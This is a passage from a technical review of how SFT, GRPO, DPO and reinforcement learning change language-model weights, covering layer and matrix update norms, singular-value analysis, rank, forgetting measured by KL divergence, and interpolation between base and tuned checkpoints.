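| 27 to 35 | 0.46–0.65 | 0.11–0.24 | 0.06 |

When there was nothing to learn, all parts of the model moved by nearly the same amount, as we would expect from noise. Learning facts moved the last quarter of the layers about twice as far as the first quarter, while learning the skill moved the last quarter least. These distances are absolute norms, but both kinds of training started from the same weights, so dividing by the starting norms would not remove the contrast between facts and skill.

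Which layers move most therefore depends on more than the architecture. The profile for facts resembles the one Zhao and colleagues found in OLMo 2 13B, where the final layer also moved about twice as far as the early ones. This resemblance doesn't show that OLMo 2 was mainly learning facts, because Tang and Yang's "facts" were random lookup tables and other kinds of data might produce a similar profile.

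There is less evidence about preference training and reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues counted the unchanged weights in each layer after DPO and after PRIME, and found similar shares in nearly all layers and in all seven matrix types. Because the unchanged share depends mostly on the relative change, this suggests that the relative changes were also fairly even. Per-layer norms would test this more directly, but none of the studies discussed here report them for a DPO or PPO update.

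### Query and key matrices in SFT and GRPO

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025) compared matrix types by training the instruct version of OLMo 2 7B with two methods on the same set of about 91,000 school mathematics problems. The first was GRPO, which rewarded correct answers in the right format, and the second was SFT on answers written by DeepSeek-R1. They kept the batch sizes, number of questions, random seed and learning-rate schedule as similar as they could.

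The comparison used different learning rates because GRPO worked most reliably at about 10⁻⁶ and became unstable at higher rates, while SFT needed about 5 × 10⁻⁵ to work well. The relative changes ranged from about 0.00105 to 0.0014 for GRPO and from 0.04 to 0.07 for SFT. SFT moved the matrices roughly 40 to 50 times as far with a learning rate 50 times as high, so the learning rate could explain the whole difference. For 500 steps, the noise estimate for Adam gives 0.0011 for GRPO and 0.056 for SFT, both within the measured ranges.

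SFT and GRPO both changed the query and key matrices most, especially in the middle layers, and the value and output matrices less. SFT also changed the MLP matrices more in the middle layers than in the early ones. The differences were modest. The most-changed matrix moved about a third farther than the least-changed one under GRPO, and about 75% farther under SFT.

Rajani and colleagues suggest that training changes which tokens attention focuses on but not the information it passes on from them. Alternatively, the query and key matrices may show larger relative changes only because their weights are smaller. If every weight moved equally far, a matrix with weights a quarter smaller would have a relative change a third larger. Comparing the typical weight size in each matrix would test this. GRPO's pattern is less certain than SFT's because its changes are about the size of the rounding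 error in bf16, the format the researchers used for training.

They then tested whether these patterns could improve SFT. In one run they froze the middle-layer MLPs, which earlier research had linked to recalling facts. In another they trained only the query and key matrices. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the SFT columns show results after three passes through the data. GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

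| Test | Before training | GRPO | SFT | SFT, middle MLPs frozen | SFT, query and key only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35 | 40 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| GSM8K | 80 | 78 | 56 | 64 | 78 |
| GPQA Diamond | 27 | 28 | 25 | 36 | 26 |
| MMLU | 62 | 59 | 58 | 57 | 56 |
| MMLU-Pro | 18 | 17 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| IFEval, whole prompts | 68 | 47 | 33 | 36 | 26 |

Freezing the middle MLPs during SFT did not protect the model's MMLU score, which was 57% with freezing and 58% without. Rajani and colleagues had suspected that SFT's larger changes to these MLPs damaged the model's knowledge. But SFT lowered MMLU by only 4 points, and GRPO lowered it by 3 even though it moved the weights far less. SFT's largest loss was in following instructions.

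The gain on GPQA Diamond is more encouraging, but it comes from one run on only 198 questions. The researchers call the freezing experiments inconclusive. These experiments used only SFT, so the results don't show whether the same restrictions would work for GRPO.

Training only the query and key matrices, the ones with the largest relative changes, removed the gain on MATH-500 and gave the lowest scores on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and IFEval. This is not surprising, because they hold only about 17% of the weights in the seven matrix types.

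### Other models give different rankings

Zhu and colleagues don't list update sizes by matrix type, but they do report how much the weights changed by different runs would overlap by chance. We can use this to estimate the share of each matrix that changed. If each run changes a share p of the weights at random positions, the expected Jaccard overlap is p / (2 − p). For the 13th block of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this implies that the RLVR runs changed about 64% of the value weights, 60% of the query weights, 58% of the key weights, 54% of the output weights, and between 61% and 62% of the weights in each MLP matrix.

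The value matrix therefore changed most in this block. By the bell-curve formula for unchanged weights, the relative changes would range from about 0.32% for the output matrix to 0.44% for the value matrix. The spread is again modest, but one block may not represent the whole model.

The attention output matrix can also change the most. *ISO* (2026) compares SFT on another model's answers with RLVR, both starting from Qwen2.5-14B. SFT changed the singular values by a relative distance of about 0.01 for most matrix types, but by up to about 0.4 for the attention output matrix. RLVR barely changed the singular values of any matrix.

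Rotating a matrix changes its weights but not its singular values, so the weights can change a lot while the singular values change little. But the singular values can't move farther than the weights do, so if the 0.4 is a share of the starting norm, the output matrix must have moved by at least 40%. The choice of measure therefore doesn't explain why the output matrix changed relatively little in OLMo 2 7B, and the model or the training data is a more likely reason.

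Ranking matrices by absolute norm can produce yet another order. Tang and Yang list the update norm for each matrix type in Qwen3-4B, summed over all layers. The gate matrix has the largest norm and the value matrix the smallest. But in LoRA, random movement produces an update whose norm grows with the square root of the number of outputs, so they also list the norms divided by that square root.

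| Matrix | Outputs per layer | Norm after learning facts | Norm / √outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 9,728 | 1.76 | 0.0178 |
| Up | 9,728 | 1.61 | 0.0163 |
| Query | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.0148 |
| Down | 2,560 | 0.81 | 0.0160 |
| Output | 2,560 | 0.74 | 0.0146 |
| Key | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.0141 |
| Value | 1,024 | 0.40 | 0.0125 |

The gate matrix's norm is 4.4 times the value matrix's, but only 1.4 times after the adjustment, so most of the apparent ranking comes from the shapes of the matrices. A different matrix type ranks first in each of the four models, so there is no good evidence for a general rule about which type changes most.

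### Embeddings, output head and normalization weights

Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO and PRIME changed almost none of the normalization weights. *Sparsity Curse* describes the same pattern in 7-billion-parameter models after SFT and RLVR. Rounding is probably the main reason. Normalization weights are often close to 1, and the bf16 values on either side of 1 are about 0.9961 and 1.0078. A weight of 1 has to fall by about 0.002 or rise by about 0.004 before its stored value changes. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 1,000 ordinary Adam steps would move it by about 0.001 even if they all went in the same direction.

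The normalization weights may therefore move about as far as other weights in the 32-bit master copy, but their relative change would still be tiny. A movement of 0.00003 is 0.15% of a weight of 0.02 but only 0.003% of a weight of 1. With more extensive training, some of the stored normalization weights do change. Wang compared every stored tensor (a matrix or vector of weights) in two base models with its counterpart in the instruct version. All 291 tensors in Llama-3.1-8B differed, as did all but 2 of the 339 in Qwen2.5-7B, and those 2 were bias vectors. So every normalization vector had at least one changed entry.

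In the models that *Sparsity Curse* covers, RLVR rarely changed the embedding table or the output head. SFT changed the output head substantially but left the embedding table almost untouched. This is probably because a token's row in the embedding table receives a gradient only when that token appears in the text, while every prediction sends a gradient to every row of the output head. Some small models use a single table for both, so their embeddings receive both kinds of gradient. Qwen3-0.6B is one of them, which may help explain Altaf's finding that post-training changed its embeddings by 13%.

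Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) report a very different result for Qwen3-14B in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*. Their table gives the percentage of weights that changed in each part of the model.

| Part of the model | SFT on short answers | SFT on long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 97.04 | 97.04 | 97.03 |
| Layers | 97.87 | 97.84 | 97.94 |
| Normalization weights | 55.23 | 55.23 | 55.23 |
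| Output head | 97.89 | 97.88 | 97.94 |

Zhu and colleagues compared the UniReason models discussed earlier with Qwen3-14B-Base and found that reinforcement learning had changed 31.7% of the weights and SFT on long reasoning had changed 81.2%. Bai and colleagues conclude instead that the two methods change a similar share of the weights, so the differences in behaviour must come from the training objectives. But they say they used SFT and reinforcement learning checkpoints that other researchers had released, and these appear to be the same UniReason models, so they probably subtracted the wrong starting checkpoint.

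The table also points to a shared error, because three separate training runs would be very unlikely to each change exactly 55.23% of the normalization weights. The match makes sense if none of the runs changed the stored normalization weights and Bai and colleagues measured all three from the tuned Qwen3-14B. The overall share of changed weights, about 97.8%, is also almost the same as the 97.9% that Altaf found for Alibaba's post-training of Qwen3-8B.

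If this explanation is right, the table shows that Alibaba's post-training changed nearly all of Qwen3-14B's embeddings, layer weights and output head, but only about 55% of its normalization weights. The 98% figure is therefore not good evidence that reinforcement learning changes nearly all stored weights.

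## Does a small distance mean a small change in behaviour?

A model's behaviour can change a lot even when its weights move only a small distance. Reinforcement learning moved MiMo-7B's weights only 0.2% from the base model, yet its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 9.6% to 49.7%. A random change much larger than that can leave a model barely able to do arithmetic, while a trained change of the same size improves the model. The direction of an update matters at least as much as its length. A very large distance is still a useful warning that two models may not be interchangeable.

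### Equal distances, different effects

The MiMo scores come from Qi and colleagues, who ran the same five tests on nearly all the checkpoints whose distances they measured. SFT on the same base model moved the weights about 95 times as far as reinforcement learning and raised the average to 65.6%. Reinforcement learning therefore produced about 70% of SFT's gain with about 1% of the distance. Some of that gain may have been easy to achieve, because a base model can lose points by not stating its final answer in the expected form.

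A larger change in weights can also improve a model's score less. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 35.8% before post-training. PPO changed its weights by 0.1% and raised the score to 50.1%, while the SFT stage of a model called Eurus-2 changed them by 2.4% and resulted in a score of 35.0%.

Rounding a 32-bit model to bf16 changes its weights by about 0.15%, nearly as much as reinforcement learning changed MiMo's. Developers routinely round models this way because it hardly affects the outputs.

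Altaf tested larger random changes on Qwen3-0.6B, whose weights moved by 12.7% in post-training. For each attention and MLP matrix, Altaf added a random update with the same norm as the real one. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each version solved.

| Model | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5 |
| Base model plus a random update (two draws) | 4.1 and 4.8 |
| Base model plus an update with the real strengths but random directions | 5.8 |
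| Instruct model (base plus the real update) | 64.5 |
| Instruct model plus a random update | 11.9 |

The third row is the most informative because its update matched the real one in length and in how unevenly that length was spread over different directions, and only the directions were random. The base and instruct models had different prompts, so the 5-point difference between them may partly reflect the prompts rather than post-training, but prompts can't explain a fall from 60% to 5%.

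The measured damage depends on the test. On Wikipedia text, the random updates raised the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts each token, from 18.1 to 33.1. The real update raised it further, to 50.1, because a chat model is no longer tuned to predict plain web text. Altaf used only one model and one mathematics test, and a random update of 0.2% would presumably do far less harm than one of 12.7%.

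In Altaf's DPO runs, trained updates of the same length also differed in effect. The update norm was 1.37 both with real preference labels and with half of them swapped at random. On about 190 new pairs of answers, the two models trained on real labels favored the preferred answer 65% and 74% of the time. The model trained with swapped labels did so 51% of the time, no better than chance.

### Three ways to change a matrix

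Singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into channels, also gives a more precise way to describe an update's direction:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Channel i maps the input direction vᵢ to the output direction uᵢ and scales it by the singular value σᵢ. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The channels with the largest singular values have the strongest effect.

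For example, a matrix with rows (3, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) sends input 1 to output 1 with strength 3, sends input 2 to output 2 with strength 1, and does not use input 3. The three updates below all have a norm of 0.2.

| Update (rows) | What changes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) | The strength of the first channel rises to 3.2 | Rescaling |
| (0, 0.2, 0), (0, 0, 0) | Some of input 2 now reaches output 1 | Remixing |
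| (0, 0, 0.2), (0, 0, 0) | The matrix starts to read input 3 | Outside the frame |

Qi and colleagues divide every update into these three parts. They compute P = UᵀΔWV, where the columns of U and V are the base matrix's directions. The diagonal of P is the rescaling part, the other entries are the remixing part, and the part of the update that P doesn't capture lies outside the frame. The three parts are at right angles, so their squared norms add up to that of the whole update. Square matrices have no outside part, because their channels cover every input and output direction.

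The researchers then added individual parts back to the starting checkpoint and repeated the mathematics tests. The table gives average scores for four of the models.

| Training | Before | Full update | Rescaling only | Remixing only | Outside only | All but rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, reinforcement learning | 9.6 | 49.7 | 10.5 | 36.8 | 39.9 | 47.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B, SFT | 7.3 | 61.1 | 2.8 | 40.9 | 19.3 | 62.0 |
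| Klear-Reasoner-8B, SFT | 21.2 | 60.4 | 14.0 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, SFT | 31.3 | 49.2 | 6.4 | 31.3 | 18.5 | 28.9 |

The full update had raised the average score by at least one point in 25 cases. In 24 of these, removing the rescaling part left the score within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, whose teacher has 671 billion parameters. Without the rescaling part, it scored lower than its base model and often kept changing its approach without reaching an answer. It wrote "Wait" an average of 172 times per answer, up from 46.

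The 24 successes are less surprising than they sound, because the rescaling part that the researchers removed is usually tiny. It accounts for at most 0.1% of the squared norm in 14 of the 17 reinforcement learning and preference updates. A random update to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix would have a rescaling share of 1/4,096, or about 0.02%, since only that fraction of P's entries lie on the diagonal.

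They recognized this problem and ran a control on the two SFT models with large rescaling parts, removing a random component of the same norm instead. For Klear-Reasoner, removing the rescaling part lowered the score by 4.3 points and removing the random component lowered it by 15.2, so rescaling mattered less than its size would suggest. For the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the drops were 20.3 points for rescaling and 5.0 for the random component. The only two cases that can test the claim therefore give opposite results.

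MiMo's remixing part alone raised the score by 27 points and its outside part alone raised it by 30, while the full update raised it by 40, so either part was enough for most of the improvement. Klear-Reasoner's two parts each lowered the score below the base model's when applied alone, but together they raised it by 35 points. Parts of a large update can depend on one another, so applying half of an update may produce much more or much less than half of its effect.

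### Do SFT and reinforcement learning use different directions?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that RLVR avoids the strongest channels of each pretrained matrix, while SFT targets them. They measured how far the directions of these channels rotated during training and how much their singular values changed. RLVR barely rotated the directions and left the singular values almost identical. SFT produced substantially larger changes in both.

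Qi and colleagues found no such clean division. The rescaling share of nine of their eleven SFT updates was no higher than that of the reinforcement learning updates. The balance between remixing and outside parts mostly followed the shapes of the matrices. In OLMo 2 7B, the four attention matrices are square and the three MLP matrices measure 4,096 by 11,008. A random update to that model would have an average outside share of

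3 × (1 − 4,096/11,008) / 7 ≈ 0.27.

The measured shares were between 0.26 and 0.27 for its SFT, DPO and RLVR stages alike.

The two results are easier to reconcile once we account for the size of the updates. A mathematical bound that Zhu and colleagues use limits the rotation of the strongest channels:

sin(angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / gap.

Here ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update, and the gap is the difference between the weakest singular value in the leading group and the strongest one outside it. A smaller update can cause less rotation. In Klear-Reasoner, one of the main examples, SFT moved the weights about 145 times as far as the reinforcement learning that followed. With such a large difference in size, even two updates with identical shapes would produce very different rotations.

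Qi and colleagues report the largest change in any singular value as a share of the matrix's largest one. Dividing this by the relative change of the weights gives a rough correction for distance. Leaving out the models whose starting checkpoint is in doubt, the ratio is between 0.04 and 0.1 for seven of ten SFT updates and for 13 of 16 DPO or reinforcement learning updates. Rounding makes the smallest figures imprecise, but there is no sign that reinforcement learning changes the singular values less than SFT does per unit of distance.

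The three SFT updates with higher ratios, between 0.2 and 0.4, are Klear-Reasoner, OLMo 3 7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Long training on reasoning text may therefore disturb the leading channels more than the size of the update alone would predict. This is narrower than claiming a general difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, and the evidence comes partly from a model that Zhu and colleagues chose as an example of SFT.

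Zhu and colleagues also tried to steer reinforcement learning toward the leading channels. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with ordinary LoRA and with PiSSA, a variant that starts its two trainable matrices from the strongest channels of the pretrained matrix, using three LoRA widths and three learning rates. PiSSA brought no clear gain, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed early. This fits their theory, but PiSSA's matrices can also start with larger entries than LoRA's, which would make the same learning rate move the full weight matrix farther. Comparing the two methods at equal update norms would separate these explanations.

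### How an update can be both full rank and concentrated

The rank of an update is the number of its own channels with nonzero strength. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning updates have more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, while Altaf calls fine-tuning updates concentrated. Both descriptions can be true of the same matrix, because rank includes even very weak channels.

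An update with one channel of strength 10 and 999 channels of strength 1 has a rank of 1,000. Its stable rank is its squared norm (100 + 999 = 1,099) divided by the squared strength of its strongest channel (100), or about 11. The stable rank is much lower because it depends heavily on the strongest channel, whereas rank counts all the channels equally.

Real updates also have a few strong channels and a long tail of weak ones. In Altaf's SFT run on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the strongest channel held 4.2% of the update's squared norm, compared with 0.6% for a random matrix, and the update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower. Counting channels with at least 1% of the strongest channel's strength makes the update look almost like noise, because 97% of the possible channels qualify, compared with 99.6% for the random matrix. With a 10% cutoff the gap is wider, at 79% for the update and 96% for the random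 matrix.

Even text with little to learn can produce a concentrated update. When Altaf trained the model on Wikipedia articles with their words in random order, one channel held 9% of the update's squared norm. This was the most concentrated update of all, and Altaf could not explain why.

The weak channels seem to matter less. Altaf removed the weakest 17% of the channels from Qwen3-0.6B's post-training update. These channels held 1.1% of the update's squared norm, and removing them hardly changed accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems. When Altaf kept only about the strongest eighth of the channels, the update lost 59% of its squared norm, but accuracy fell by only 4.2 points.

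The Timber paper, which introduces a method for editing instruct models, reports that post-training barely changes the effective rank of the weights themselves (W, not the update), and concludes that post-training is superficial. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix's strength is spread over its channels. A small change in it is weak evidence for that conclusion, because it can stay almost the same even when the model stops working. In Qwen3-0.6B, the random updates that wrecked the model changed the effective rank of W by only 0.5%, and the real update changed it by 0.13%.

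### Predicting what a model forgets

Training on a new task can make a model worse at older ones, which researchers call forgetting. Weight distance takes little compute to measure, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that KL divergence predicts forgetting much better.

Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested each on the new task and on six older benchmarks, including MMLU and tests of instruction following and programming. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the older abilities than SFT. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of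 older abilities.

Comparing predictors of forgetting required many more runs than were practical with a language model, so the researchers used a three-layer toy network. They trained it on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then on the digits alone, counting any even label as correct for an even digit and any odd label as correct for an odd one. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the clothing images. They tried 15 learning rates and several other settings, which produced about 500 checkpoints for each training method.

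For each candidate measure, R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted quadratic function of that measure explains.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, averaged over the original model's outputs | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, averaged over the trained model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
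| Weight change, strongest channel only | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |

The researchers measured KL on the digits, the new task, so they could predict forgetting without any clothing images. Rank and sparsity could not predict forgetting, because every update had full rank and none was sparse at 32-bit precision.

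Two further experiments suggest that the outputs a model learns matter more than the training method. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose SFT labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible KL, the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a network trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as reinforcement learning itself. This fits their theorem that reinforcement learning tends toward the correct solution with the smallest KL. However, they have no explanation for why a larger KL on one task should harm performance on another.

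The weight results deserve some caution because they come only from the toy network. The table includes neither the Frobenius norm nor the relative change, the measures that most studies of language models report. For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues give an R² of 0.71 for KL but no figure for weight distance, so it is still an inference that KL predicts forgetting better there. Two of the weight measures also predicted forgetting moderately well, with an R² of 0.58.

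Rajani and colleagues' experiments on the language model OLMo 2 7B offer a small check. SFT moved the weights 40 to 50 times as far as GRPO but lost less than twice as much performance on MMLU and instruction following.

### What lies between the base and tuned weights?

Another way to test whether two models are close is to mix their weights and see whether the mixtures work. Wang replaced the layers of a tuned model with

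W(α) = αW_base + (1 − α)W_tuned

and raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Wang did this for one layer at a time and then for all layers together, measuring the loss on Wikipedia text at each step. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Its unit is the nat, and a rise of one nat means that p has typically fallen by a factor of about 2.7.

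The table gives the largest rise above the tuned model's loss. The distances for Qwen2.5-1.5B and its two specialist versions are Altaf's.

| Tuned model | Relative change | Worst single layer (nats) | All layers (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.006 | 0.0016 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.012 | 0.0062 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.0004 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 2.76 | 2.68 |
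| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.92 | 9.09 | 6.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.56 | 6.52 | 7.75 |

In the four models that changed least, moving any single layer toward the base weights raised the loss by at most 0.0062 nats. When all the layers moved together, the loss fell smoothly and ended 0.04 to 0.09 nats lower. Every mixture of tuned and base weights along the way therefore predicted ordinary text at least as well as the tuned model.

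Llama-3.2-1B looks very different. The loss climbed from 3.22 nats with the tuned model's layers to a peak of 5.91 with the base model's layers. That endpoint is a hybrid, because Wang mixed only the layers and kept the tuned model's embedding table, final normalization and output head. The base model itself would have a lower loss, so the rise is not a barrier between two working models. Almost all of the increase came from the last layer, which feeds directly into the tuned normalization and output head. Replacing that layer alone raised the loss by 2.76 nats, slightly more than replacing every layer. Replacing the first layer added 0.15 nats, and replacing interior layers had almost no effect.

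The same caution applies to the two specialist models, whose losses also rose toward a hybrid endpoint. But in Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, 27 of the 28 layers each raised the loss by more than 0.1 nats when replaced alone, so the mismatch ran through almost the whole model. Replacing only the first layer raised the loss more than replacing all 28, presumably because the base model's layers are at least compatible with one another.

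Models can mix well even when the distance between them is above 0.1. Altaf shrank Qwen3-0.6B's update, which has a relative change of 0.127, to about three-quarters of its original size, and accuracy on the full set of GSM8K problems rose from 62.3% to 65.8%. For GPQA-Diamond, Altaf shrank the update to about two-thirds of its original size, and accuracy fell from 25.9% to 22.9%, although with 198 questions this drop could be chance. Because Altaf shrank the update by a different amount for each test, the results can't show whether the best point between the base and tuned weights depends on the task.

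The models at the two ends of a smooth path can also behave differently. When Wang replaced all 32 layers of the tuned Mistral-7B with the base model's, its MMLU score stayed about the same (61.1% before and 61.5% after), but its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 59.3% to 51.7%. In a small test with 12 prompts, the model with the replaced layers tended to continue the text instead of following the instruction. A 0.6% change in the weights was enough to produce these differences, which the loss on Wikipedia text did not reveal.

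### Distance as a warning sign

Distance is most useful for deciding when to investigate. A relative change near 1 suggests continued pretraining or the wrong starting checkpoint, and layers from the two models probably won't work together. Wang recommends extra caution above 0.10, where automatic tests of which layers to share were too optimistic for Llama-3.2-1B.

Below that level, distance is a poor guide to how much a model's score will fall when its layers are replaced with the base model's. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B had almost the same relative change, 0.049 and 0.045. Replacing 12 of Gemma's 26 layers lowered its MMLU score by 5.2 points, while replacing all 32 of Llama's layers lowered its score by 2.7. A small change in weights can also change behaviour in important ways, as MiMo's 0.2% update shows.

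Wang found a correlation of 0.82 between the relative change in weights and the gain in MMLU score across eight pairs of base and instruct models. The Mistral model and the two larger Qwen models, whose weights moved by at most 1.5%, had flat or slightly lower scores after post-training. Gemma-2-2B and the two Llama-3.2 models gained 5 to 9 points.

Eight models are too few to support a firm conclusion. The usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.82 with eight data points runs from about 0.3 to 0.97. That interval also assumes the models are independent, but three are from the Qwen2.5 family and three are Llamas. The models with the largest gains were also small, so they may have had more room to improve. Wang notes that each MMLU score has an error of about 1.2 points and that post-training does not directly target MMLU. The distances are also uncertain, because some of Wang's figures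 are inconsistent with each other.

The scores from Qi and colleagues allow a similar calculation for mathematics. Without the UniReason models, whose starting checkpoint is doubtful, the correlation between relative change and gain is 0.83 for the ten SFT updates. Much of that correlation comes from the four models trained on long reasoning, which moved farthest and whose training aimed most directly at hard problems. For the 15 preference and reinforcement learning updates with a separate distance, the correlation is −0.14, so distance was almost unrelated to improvement in this group.
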